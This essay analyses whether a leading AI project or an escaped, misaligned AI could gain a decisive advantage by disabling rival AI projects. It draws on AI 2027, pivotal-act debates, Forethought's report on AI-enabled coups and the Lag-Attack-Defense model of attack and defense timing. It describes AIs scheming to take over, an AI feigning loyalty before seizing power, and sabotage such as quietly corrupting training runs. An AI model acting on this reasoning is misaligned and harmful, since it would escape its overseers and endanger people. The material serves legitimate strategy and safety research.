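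AI 2027 ends with a singleton even though nobody disabled the second-best project. The AI Futures Project explains how two AIs that don't trust each other could agree to replace themselves with a successor they design together. Each side watches the other replace its old AI with the new one, a little at a time. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own computers that already run the new AI, as well as all of the other side's computers. The group concedes that nobody could build such a successor today, because there is no known way to give a superintelligence exactly the goals that both sides agreed on.

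Agent-5's desire for a compromise is a more doubtful part of the story. DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, and by the middle of that year Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field. An AI with that much of an advantage might expect to win a fight. The story's only explanation is that the AIs didn't want to fight each other, which would be more convincing if they were closer in ability.

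The AI Futures Project says it is guessing here. It compares predicting what such AIs would do to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and says it explored many other versions. In a later variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind at the start of 2027. The variant also drops an assumption from the more hopeful of AI 2027's two endings, in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, because an AI that capable might not "go down without a fight".

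### The pivotal act

Some people who fear an AI like Sable have asked whether a careful developer should stop other developers first. Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for this. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by pimpale, defines it as using an aligned AI (one that does what its makers intend) to halt all competing and potentially unsafe AI projects without asking anyone's permission.

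In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky gave the example of burning all the GPUs in the world. He wasn't recommending it, but used it as a slight overestimate of what an AI would have to be able to do to keep someone else from destroying the world a few months or years later. He had in mind microscopic machines that would hunt down the GPUs, not a cyberattack. But the example gives an idea of how thorough a pivotal act has to be, since developers who had lost only their files could start again.

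Yudkowsky argues in his essay that an AI weak enough to be safe without great progress in alignment would also be too weak to stop everybody else. This would count against hacking as an easier pivotal act, even though an AI that could only break into computers would be less powerful, and so perhaps safer to use, than one that could build microscopic machines.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to the whole approach in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). His main worry was that such a plan could do harm long before anyone can carry it out. If an AI company intends to shut down its competitors by force, those competitors and their governments have reason to see it as an enemy. They may then race harder and cooperate less on safety, which makes the disaster the plan was meant to prevent more likely. Critch would rather have outside authorities stop dangerous projects, after developers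 have helped them see the danger.

The usual reply to Critch's objection is that governments may not act in time. Yudkowsky argued that a leading developer can't solve the problem by holding back, because GPUs are everywhere and people keep publishing better algorithms. He imagined five other actors reaching an equally dangerous capability within two years of the first. The objection and the reply could both be right, since a plan can be the only one that would eventually work and still make everyone less safe until then.

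The disagreement depends partly on how often such plans would succeed. If most companies that plan a pivotal act never get the chance to carry one out, the main effect of their planning is hostility. Planning one may be justified despite some hostility if one company is very likely to get the chance and nobody else would stop the last careless project.

Planning a cyberattack makes Critch's problem worse. pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which a country can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which stop working once other people know about them. Nuclear weapons are public, so a country can threaten to use them and may never have to. Knowledge of flaws in competitors' software is covert, because the competitors would fix the flaws if they learned of them. A developer planning such an attack couldn't use the plan as a threat and would have good reason to deny having one. Its competitors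 know this, so even an honest denial wouldn't reassure them much.

pimpale also expects anyone who is willing to use a decisive advantage to take the first opportunity that looks good enough, since waiting gives others time to catch up. An attack that seems likely to work and kills nobody could look good enough quite early. In that case, a developer might strike before its AI was capable of anything as thorough as burning all the GPUs, and leave its competitors damaged, angry and able to rebuild.

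### A coup with human leaders

Several of these attackers need nobody's help, but a company executive or a president normally depends on many people who could refuse or tell a journalist. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power in a country, argues that once AI can do the work of engineers and soldiers, a leader could replace the people who might object with AI systems that obey only that leader. An executive could also have the company's AI make the next generation of models loyal to the executive without any other human knowing.

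Forethought's report only briefly covers attacks on other AI projects. The researchers think that a project with a large enough lead could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors "or even sabotaging rival projects". Only sabotage is plainly illegal, and a company that can get what it wants from chip makers and legislators may not need to take the risk.

Forethought says much more about hacking the armed forces. Intruders can already break into military software, but people still do most of the fighting, so a hacker can't stage a coup by taking over that software. This would change if armies replaced many of their soldiers with autonomous robots and drones. An attacker with far better cyber capabilities than anyone else might then break into many of these systems at once, disable some and use the rest. The attacker wouldn't need to control the whole army,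 since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions that stopped other forces from intervening.

Forethought argues that someone could plausibly break into so many military systems at the same time. If one project's AI is much better than everyone else's at military research, Forethought says, it will probably design most of the army's systems. If the work is rushed, the AI may reuse the same software in many of them, and a small number of flaws could then be enough to compromise the majority.

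Disabling rival projects helps with the last of the six steps, in which a company without competitors still has to overcome governments with armies. Those armies would have only one advanced supplier left, so their new weapons would be more likely to share the same flaws or the same secret loyalty, and no equally capable AI from another company could check the supplier's work. The company could therefore gain political power without soldiers of its own, but only if armies rely heavily on autonomous weapons and buy them without enough testing. The process would take much longer than the cyberattack.

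Forethought argues that the leaders of a coup in the country with the most advanced AI, which in 2025 meant the United States, could ultimately go on to gain effective control over the rest of the world. It also considers the possibility that they might use an AI that only pretended to be loyal. Their coup might then succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself.

Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with hacks against AI developers, governments and the organizations that oversee developers. Such rules are hard to write because repairing a program and breaking into it both require finding its flaws. Forethought therefore suggests logging this work and having several people review the logs with help from AI. It also wants AI developers to be among the first to use powerful hacking AI, so they can find the holes in their own defenses before others do.

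These recommendations assume that everyone is safer if rival projects survive, because the projects can check one another's systems and none of them becomes the army's only supplier. The case for a pivotal act assumes instead that each surviving project is another chance for someone to build an AI that kills everyone. Both assumptions could be partly right. Forethought acknowledges that a single project could reduce racing and improve security, but objects to the power that project would have.

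### Where the scenarios differ

| Scenario | Attacker | What it does about other AI projects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | An escaped AI | Sabotages companies through computers, people and chip factories | Delay, then a pandemic that weakens everyone |
| AI 2027, during 2027 | The United States government | Launches cyberattacks on the Chinese project | Little damage at first, a 40 percent slowdown by December |
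| AI 2027, 2028 to 2030 | Two misaligned AIs | Merge their aims in one successor | A singleton that kills almost everyone |
| Burning all GPUs | A developer with an aligned AI | Destroys the chips that every project needs | Nobody else can build advanced AI |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | An executive or official | Outspends, restricts or perhaps sabotages them | Control of a country, then perhaps of the world |

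In these scenarios, a capable rival survives whenever hacking is the main weapon against it. This is some evidence that hacking is weak against such rivals, because Yudkowsky, Soares and the AI Futures Project all take AI takeover seriously and had no obvious reason to make hacking look weak. But they may be relying on the same assumption about air gaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate investigations would be. An air gap stops Sable completely, while the AI Futures Project expects skilled attackers to do substantial damage to air-gapped systems within a year.

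The scenarios also disagree about whether a leading AI would want to attack its rivals. Sable can't safely improve itself for three years, so its competitors get closer every month. Agent-4 can build a better successor within weeks, so it would gain little by attacking a project that is already falling further behind. A leading AI may therefore be most tempted to sabotage its rivals when its own progress has stalled, which is also when it has the least time if they recover.

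## How large a lead would the first AI need?

The rivals in AI 2027 and its later variant are between one and six months behind the leader. Whether that is far enough depends on how long the leader needs to prepare an attack and how long the others need to protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare these times in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft they posted for comments during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

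- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defense.
- Lag time (LT) is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's. It is the first AI's lead.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defense time (DT) is how long an AI needs after its takeoff to plan a defense and put it in place.

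Takeoff in this sense may end long before an AI is superintelligent, so it can be much shorter than Bostrom's.

Suppose the first AI's takeoff starts at time zero. Its attack can come no earlier than TT + AT. The second AI starts later by LT, so its defense can't be ready before LT + TT + DT. The first AI wins if its attack comes before that defense:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

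AT < LT + DT

The first AI's lead has to be longer than the time an attack takes minus the time a defense takes (AT − DT). If an attack takes thirty days and a defense ten, the lead has to be more than twenty days. If an attack takes less time than a defense, the first AI would win even if both AIs started at the same moment.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the lead the first AI needs does not depend on how long takeoff lasts. This is odd, since many people expect a single winner precisely because they expect a fast takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree here with Bostrom, whose twelve-month example gives the leader a decisive advantage because growth speeds up toward the end. In their model, the shape of the takeoff changes none of the three times that matter. But this assumes that both AIs' takeoffs last equally long, and that the size of the attacker's capability advantage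 does not affect whether an attack succeeds.

If the two takeoffs differ in length, with the leader's lasting TT₁ and the follower's TT₂, the condition becomes AT < LT + (TT₂ − TT₁) + DT. Suppose the leader's takeoff takes eight months because its developers are trying to make it safe, while a less careful follower's takes six. A three-month lead at the start of takeoff then shrinks to one month by the end.

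The speed of the AIs also affects how large a lead is needed. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, AT is 100, DT is 50 and LT is 51, so the leader only just wins. If both AIs had fewer resources and took 50% longer over everything, AT would be 150 and DT 75, and a lead of 51 would no longer be enough. If both were twice as fast, AT would be 50 and DT 25, and the leader would need a lead of more than 25 instead of more than 50. A lead of a few weeks might therefore be enough to win between fast AIs but not between slow ones.

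### Putting numbers into the model

Nobody knows how long the lead, the attack or the defense would last, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest two ways of working with guesses. One is to estimate only how the three times rank by length. They give example probabilities for the six possible rankings, for someone who expects leads of months, attacks and defenses that take days, and a defense that takes about half as long as an attack.

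| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the first AI win? |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | 0.70 | Yes |
| LT, DT, AT | 0.20 | Yes |
| DT, AT, LT | 0.01 | Yes |
| DT, LT, AT | 0.01 | Yes |
| AT, LT, DT | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| AT, DT, LT | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The first AI is certain to win if its lead or the defense time is longer than the attack time. The probabilities in the first four rows add up to 0.92, which is the lowest probability of a single winner that fits these guesses. The highest is 1, because the first AI might also win in the last two rows.

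The 0.92 is an example of how to use the model, not a forecast. Almost all of it comes from one guess, that the lead will be longer than the attack time. The three rows where this holds add up to 0.91. Someone could accept the rest of the model but reach a far lower figure by assuming that an attack would take as long as the lead lasts.

The other way is to give each time a probability distribution. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use normal distributions (bell curves) and get very different results from two sets of values. They don't give a unit, but days would fit.

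| LT | AT | DT | Probability that the first AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 60, standard deviation 3 | Mean 6, standard deviation 1 | Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | About 1 |
| Mean 15, standard deviation 3 | Mean 30, standard deviation 3 | Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | About 0.003 |

In the second row, LT + DT − AT has a mean of 15 + 3 − 30, or −12, and a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4. The leader wins only if this value is above zero. Zero is about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader wins about three times in a thousand.

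With these values, a small change in the lead greatly changes the leader's chance of winning. If the other figures in the second row stay the same, the leader has about a 2 percent chance with a lead of 18, an even chance with 27 and a 98 percent chance with 36. The chance rises this sharply because the standard deviations are small, and nobody today could justify such narrow estimates. If the standard deviation of the attack time were 15 instead of 3, the leader in the second row would have a 22 percent chance of winning instead of 0.3 percent. For anyone unsure how long an attack takes, neither outcome is close to certain at most leads.

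### When would an attack be worth the risk?

In the simple model, the first AI always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it choose. Let *p* be its own estimate of the chance that an attack would succeed, either because AT is less than LT + DT or because the rival doesn't bother to defend. Let *V* be how much it values a successful attack, *F* a failed one and *N* holding back. It attacks if the expected value of attacking is higher than the value of holding back:

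*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *N*

Rearranging this gives the smallest chance of success that justifies an attack:

*p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*)

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the AI and holding back is worth 60. If a failed attack still leaves it with 50, it should attack whenever its chance of success is above 20 percent. That threshold rises to 60 percent if failure leaves it with nothing, and to 80 percent if failure is worth −100. If failure leaves it no worse off than holding back, so that *F* equals *N*, any chance of success is enough.

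Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the payoff from a successful attack (*V*) to be much larger than the payoff from holding back (*N*), and *N* to be somewhat larger than the payoff from a failed attack (*F*). Holding back leaves a rival that may get in the way, or may overtake the leader and attack it later. A failed attack wastes resources and might end the leader's trade with others or provoke retaliation. They conclude that the first AI will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They also expect the second AI to defend itself if it sees any chance of being ready in time, because being disabled is so much worse than wasting effort on a defense.

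This is more convincing for a misaligned AI than for a company. A company that already sells its AI around the world might value holding back at 95 out of 100. If a failed attack would leave it with 50, it should attack only if its chance of success is at least 90 percent. The gap between *V* and *N* is therefore as important as the lead.

The second AI could also attack, but it starts late, so it succeeds only if LT + AT is less than DT. It also risks being hit while it prepares. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think an AI that didn't know whether it was first or second would therefore be more likely to defend itself than to attack. That seems right only if a defense has a reasonable chance of being ready in time. If attacks were so much faster that defending was hopeless, uncertainty about who was ahead could lead both AIs to strike early.

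More rivals make things harder for the leader, which has to meet the condition AT < LT + DT for each of them, including the closest. It may also have to divide its resources among several attacks, which makes each one take longer. With a 90 percent chance against each of five rivals, the leader would have about a 59 percent chance of disabling all five if the results were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since rivals that use the same software have the same flaws. For this reason, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count differences between AI systems as a protection against a single winner.

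### What the model leaves out

An attack counts in this model only if its harm is permanent, so attack time is the time needed to find and carry out an attack from which the rival never recovers. An AI might break into a rival's computers within days and still need months to do permanent harm. If no cyberattack can do permanent harm, no lead is long enough to win by hacking alone.

Temporary damage can still matter, because it lengthens the lead. Suppose a leader is 15 days ahead but needs a lead of more than 27 days, because the attack time is 30 days and the defense time is 3. If it first sabotages a training run and delays its rival by 20 days, its lead grows to 35 days and it can win with a second attack that does permanent damage. The model can't show this, because it allows only one round of moves. It also leaves out the victim's response to the sabotage, which would probably be to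 start work on a defense at once.

The assumption that an attack is certain to work or certain to fail is also questionable. Economists who study conflict usually give each side a chance of winning that depends on its resources. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention one such formula for two AIs that spend amounts of computing power *C*₁ and *C*₂ on the conflict. The leader's chance of winning is

*C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*)

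where *m* sets how much an advantage counts. A leader with twice the computing power wins two times in three if *m* is 1, and eight times in nine if *m* is 3. With only 1.2 times as much, it wins about 55 percent of the time in the first case and 63 percent in the second. On this view a small lead gives a small edge. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter again if outcomes weren't certain, so Bostrom's argument survives if ability decides who wins.

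They also assume that the AIs won't bargain, though rational opponents usually do better by making a deal than by fighting. They argue that neither AI could trust the other to keep a deal, since a leader that had received concessions could still gain by attacking. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein makes a similar argument about conflicts between AIs and people, expecting both sides to misjudge each other's strength and struggle to make binding promises.

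### Is attacking faster than defending?

If AT is less than DT, the leader needs almost no lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue from computer security research that it is. An intruder needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so the defender has to find them all. If each looks just long enough to find one flaw, they will probably find different ones, and the intruder gets in.

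Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that more investment on both sides can at first favor the attacker and later the defender. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite them for this point. For example, suppose a program has ten flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *q*. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, which has probability 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))^10. This probability rises until *q* reaches 1/2 and then falls.

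| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 61 percent |
| 50 percent | 94 percent |
| 90 percent | 61 percent |
| 99 percent | 9 percent |

In the last row, both sides are extremely good at finding flaws, and the defender is nearly safe because there are almost no flaws left to find. Frontier developers have large budgets and AIs that can search their code, so they may be closer to the bottom of the table than most companies. But they also keep writing new code, which contains new flaws, and they have to repair flaws as well as find them.

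The research that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on is about breaking into systems, but their model depends on how long it takes to do permanent harm. An intruder who has found a flaw still has to reach every backup, so the evidence that attackers have the advantage supports AT < DT less strongly than it appears to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also cite a 2017 paper by Slayton as more skeptical that attackers have the advantage.

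People can also start defending before their AI exists. The model counts defense time only from the end of the second AI's takeoff, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend that human engineers find and repair flaws earlier, perhaps with the help of AI tools. If the engineers finished by the end of that takeoff, DT would be zero, and the leader would need a lead longer than the whole attack time.

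### Would one project pull far ahead?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long doubted that any AI project would get a large lead. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that a single AI written by programmers would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10 percent.

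Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself and plans to dominate most industries. He compared it with the work of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had shown the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a small team with the right big idea doesn't get them by itself.

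Hanson listed conditions that make the gap between the winner and the rest larger or smaller. Gaps grow if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. They shrink if information leaks, or if competitors use common standards or need inputs from one another. Adding competitors narrows the gap between the best and the second best, but widens the gap between the best and the average. Hanson expected AI developers to share standards and content, and in that case he found it hard to imagine "one AI project zooming vastly ahead of others".

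Yudkowsky replied that AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time will each form their own concept of it, and unless someone designs a common language for them, neither can use the other's. Two AIs with different designs would have even more trouble. An AI could improve its own code much more easily than it could sell the improvement to another AI, so most of the gains would stay with the AI that made them. He also doubted that the world would fill up with specialized AIs that could match humans only as a group. He compared that to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

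Hanson answered that new technologies come in many incompatible versions at first and then settle on a standard. People who start from scratch rarely beat groups that build on each other's work.

The AIs of 2026 partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Frontier models mostly follow one basic design, and a developer can train a model on another model's answers without knowing how that model works inside, so sharing what models have learned is much easier than Yudkowsky expected. Models also learned mostly from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view that content matters more than clever design. But a single model now writes code, proves theorems and answers medical questions, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to a crowd of specialists.

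Yudkowsky also distinguished three kinds of technology. With the smoothest kind, no one wins everything even if nobody shares. With a steeper kind, someone wins unless the participants share. With the steepest, sharing isn't enough, because one participant can make a further discovery and take over, or stop sharing and build up private advantages while watching what the others publish. He put AI in the last group. This part of his reply matters most for an attack on rivals, because a leader needs to be far ahead only when it strikes. Years of leaks and copying wouldn't protect the others if a single discovery made a successful attack possible and the leader kept it secret for a month.

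Hanson thought an AI would need a great many insights to become powerful enough to take over the world. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, which he called nowhere near enough. He compared the AI with all of humanity, so it would need to be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person, which takes about 33 doublings. That comparison is wrong for hacking rivals, because the leader has to beat only the defenses of a few companies.

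The leader's speed also matters because others can react. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the AI took two years to improve itself. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but has been done before.

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, quoted in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), argues against a scenario in which a small team starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale. Today's leading developers are large companies with enormous data centers, so the part of his objection that concerns tiny starting resources doesn't apply to them. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance might change his mind.

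### What is a small lead worth?

In *Superintelligence*, a decisive advantage comes from a large lead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) ask whether a slight lead would be enough. They imagine a series of capability levels. People who want their country to race seem to assume that at some level, an AI can dominate anyone a single level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think progress may be more continuous, so that an actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29.

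Part of their case is about military power, which depends on large numbers of weapons, such as drones, that take time to manufacture. This matters less for disabling AI projects, since a leader doesn't need drones to hack into a data center. But their point about levels also applies to hacking. An AI at level 30 might easily get past human defenders but struggle against an AI at level 29 that had already searched the same code for vulnerabilities.

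The two models therefore differ on whether a small lead is enough. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, it can be, because whoever strikes before the other is ready wins completely. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's model, the outcome depends on the size of the gap in ability. The first is more plausible if a single flaw would let the attacker win completely, and the second if the attack is a long campaign against people who fight back. Permanently disabling several well-defended companies sounds more like a campaign.

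Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give reasons why leads may not last. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, since a follower can copy or steal the leader's model. A country that expects to lose the race may sabotage the leader.

An AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one within months. One reply is that such rapid progress would also make the developers more likely to lose control of their AI, so no human actor would gain the advantage. This is a good answer to a government that wants to race, but it doesn't help much against the singleton argument, because an AI that escapes its makers' control could disable the other projects itself.

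In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Millidge expects several powerful AIs instead of one, partly because the gaps between competitors are narrow. He adds that gains in intelligence may bring less and less extra power, and that hardware is hard to scale up quickly.

### Leads at the end of 2026

The top developers are very close, at least in the models they release. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an index of model ability on October 28. Three weeks later Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, and Artificial Analysis ranked it behind the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. First place changed hands within three weeks, which suggests that leads among the top three last weeks, perhaps a month or two.

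Other developers are further behind. The best models whose weights anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the leaders by some months. Amazon released Ergo, an American model with downloadable weights, on December 1. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

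One reason followers stay close is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer gets much of the benefit of the leader's research without paying for it or breaking into the leader's systems. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that an American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

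Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but probably not past it, and it works only on models that the leader lets others use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. Rivals can't distill those, so the real gaps may be larger than the public rankings suggest. They may also be smaller, or even reversed, since several companies are holding models back. Outsiders don't know who is ahead, and the companies may not know either. Under this uncertainty, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect an AI to defend itself rather than attack.

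How far ahead these leads would put the first AI depends on the speed of progress. The evaluation group METR measures AI models by a time horizon, counted in hours of skilled human work, much like the hacking horizon in AI 2027's forecast. In November 2026, METR reported that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much longer the leader's horizon would be if horizons doubled at that pace, and if they doubled every month.

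| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 4,096 times |

Respondents to the AI Futures Project's poll guessed that a 10- to 50-fold advantage would be enough to slow a rival by about a third. If hacking horizons grew at METR's pace, reaching that advantage would take a lead of about 12 to 20 months, several times longer than any lead that seems likely today. If horizons doubled every month, the lead needed would be about three to six months. These figures are rough, because they rest on guesses and METR's tasks aren't hacking tasks. They still suggest that today's leads are too short even for an attack that only slows a rival down.

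The Lag-Attack-Defense model requires a smaller lead. With a two-month lead and a defense that takes one month, the first AI would win if it could permanently disable its rivals in under three months. That is plenty of time to break into their systems, but not much time to permanently stop several large companies.

### How automated research could change this

AI systems do a growing share of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. If this continues, the leading project's AI will help build its successor, so the lead may matter more.

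A leader can get further ahead in ability without its lead time growing. Suppose it is two months ahead when it builds an AI that triples the speed of its research. In the next two months it makes what would have been six months of progress. The follower then reaches the point where the leader built its AI, triples its own speed, and needs two months to get to where the leader is now. The gap in ability has tripled, but the lead is still two months.

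A fast takeoff therefore helps the leader mainly by speeding up everything else. The leader's AI is further ahead of its rival's at any given moment, which matters if ability decides who wins. AT and DT also shrink as the AIs speed up, so the leader needs a shorter lead. If an attack took 90 days and a defense 30, the leader would need a 60-day lead. AIs that worked three times as fast would cut that to 20 days, about the size of the leads at the end of 2026.

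LT itself grows only if the follower can't repeat the leader's steps on the same schedule. That could happen if research speed depended mostly on computing power and the leader could buy far more of it, or if the leader kept its best models to itself so that nobody could distill them. LT could also shrink, because the leader may run out of easy improvements first, and a follower that learned which methods worked could skip the ones that failed.

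A leader that wanted to get far enough ahead to attack its rivals would have a good reason to stop selling access to its best models, but companies also do this for safety. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. A pause meant to lengthen its lead would have looked much the same to its rivals.

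## Would a cyberattack stop a rival or only delay it?

A developer that is only weeks ahead gains little from damage that its rivals can repair within days. A longer setback might be enough even if the rivals eventually recovered, because the developer could use the time to build a lead they could never close. Bostrom's scenario of a twelve-month takeoff helps to show how long the setback would have to last.

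### How long a delay would be enough

In Bostrom's example, the leader is six months ahead, reaches the crossover at month 9 and has a superintelligence at month 12. With a one-month lead, which is closer to the gaps at the end of 2026, the follower reaches the crossover at month 10, so both AIs are improving themselves explosively by month 12.

The table shows where the follower would be at month 12 if an attack cost it some time before its crossover.

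| Time the follower loses | Follower's crossover | Follower's position at month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 10 | Two months past crossover |
| 10 days | Early in month 11 | Almost two months past crossover |
| 1 month | Month 11 | One month past crossover |
| 2 months | Month 12 | At crossover |
| 3 months | Month 13 | One month short of crossover |
| 5 months | Month 15 | Three months short of crossover |

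The attack has to delay the follower by more than two months, which is the time from crossover to superintelligence (three months) minus the lead (one month). If preparing the attack takes people and computers away from the leader's own research, the delay has to be longer by the time the leader loses. A leader that lost two weeks would need to set the follower back by more than two and a half months.

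The attack also has to come early. An attack that stopped the follower's work completely could begin just before month 10. One that only halved the follower's speed would have to begin before month 8, because the follower would lose only two weeks in each month. A 40 percent slowdown would have to begin before month 7, when the leader's own AI is still two months short of its crossover. The leader would therefore have to attack with an AI well short of superintelligence, and start preparing even earlier.

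A follower that had passed its crossover might still be helpless against a finished superintelligence, in which case the leader wouldn't need to attack. Bostrom's simple growth model gives some idea of how much the extra time matters. If two projects follow its curve one month apart, the leader is about 40 times as capable as the follower by the time the leader has grown a thousandfold from its crossover. If they are three months apart, the ratio is about 120.

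### What a developer would have to rebuild

Whether a cyberattack could delay a developer by two months depends on what it damages. Few figures on such delays are public. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its research questions how long a country would need to make its own AI chips, build a data center or reach a given level of model capability.

Deleting a rival's model weights would be devastating if the rival had only one copy, but a developer can easily keep several, including one on a drive that it has unplugged and locked away. A file the size of Sable's weights would fit on one large hard drive and take less than two hours to send over a ten-gigabit connection. If the developer sells its model, the many machines that answer customers also hold copies. An intruder would have to erase every copy before anyone reacted. With one good copy, the developer could be running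 its model again within hours or days, although making sure the intruder was gone might take longer.

If no copy of the model survived, the developer would have to repeat the training run, though probably faster than the first time, because its staff would already know which methods worked. It would also have to rebuild its code and data if every copy were lost, but these usually exist in many places. Losing the records of past experiments might do more damage, since a developer may not back up thousands of failed trials as carefully as its finished model.

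Intruders can also spoil a training run while it is going on, and the time lost depends mostly on how long the damage stays hidden. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, so if an intruder crashes a 90-day run on day 60, the developer can go back to the latest snapshot and may lose only a day. If the intruder instead quietly corrupts the run from day 20 and nobody notices until it ends, the developer loses 70 days, or all 90 if it has no clean snapshot.

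Data centers are harder to replace than files, but erasing the software that runs one leaves its chips intact. The staff would have to clean thousands of machines and reinstall their software, which might take days or weeks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) mentions attacks on a data center's cooling or on nearby power plants as ways to disrupt a project openly. Modern processors normally slow down or switch off when they get too hot, so a cooling failure would probably stop the work without destroying most of the chips. A developer that lost a large share of its chips would have to wait for a factory to make more, which could easily take longer than two months.

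A power cut can do lasting damage to equipment that can't stop suddenly. In April 2021 a blackout hit Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. David Albright, who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, told The Intercept (2021) that power is easy to restore, but that an abrupt loss of both main and backup power would have wrecked some of the centrifuges. These fast-spinning machines shake themselves apart unless they slow down gradually. Chips don't have this weakness, so in a blackout an AI developer would mostly lose the hours without power and the work since its last snapshot. Broken transformers or generators would be a bigger problem, because replacements may take months to arrive.

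Staff who were locked out of their tools could resume work on other computers or at another company. How soon they could rebuild would depend mostly on how quickly their employer could get chips.

### Saudi Aramco's recovery

One attack suggests that reported recovery times depend a lot on who reports them. On August 15, 2012, malware erased data on computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. It hit about three in four of the company's estimated 40,000 workstations, according to The Register's *Hack on Saudi Aramco hit 30,000 workstations, oil firm admits* (2012). Aramco said that ten days later it had restored its main internal network services, cleaned the workstations and returned them to use.

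Chris Kubecka, a security consultant whom Aramco hired after the attack, described much worse damage in CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015). Kubecka said the attack had partly wiped or destroyed 35,000 computers and that Aramco needed five months to bring its system back online. Employees used typewriters and fax machines. For a while the company couldn't take payment from tank trucks, and after 17 days it began giving oil away inside the country. Aramco didn't respond when CNNMoney asked it to confirm this account.

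Both accounts could be accurate if the company restored basic services in ten days and took five months to rebuild its whole network securely. In the one-month-lead example, though, the length of the setback decides whether the follower has reached its crossover by month 12. The follower would be almost two months past it after a ten-day setback, but three months short of it after a five-month setback.

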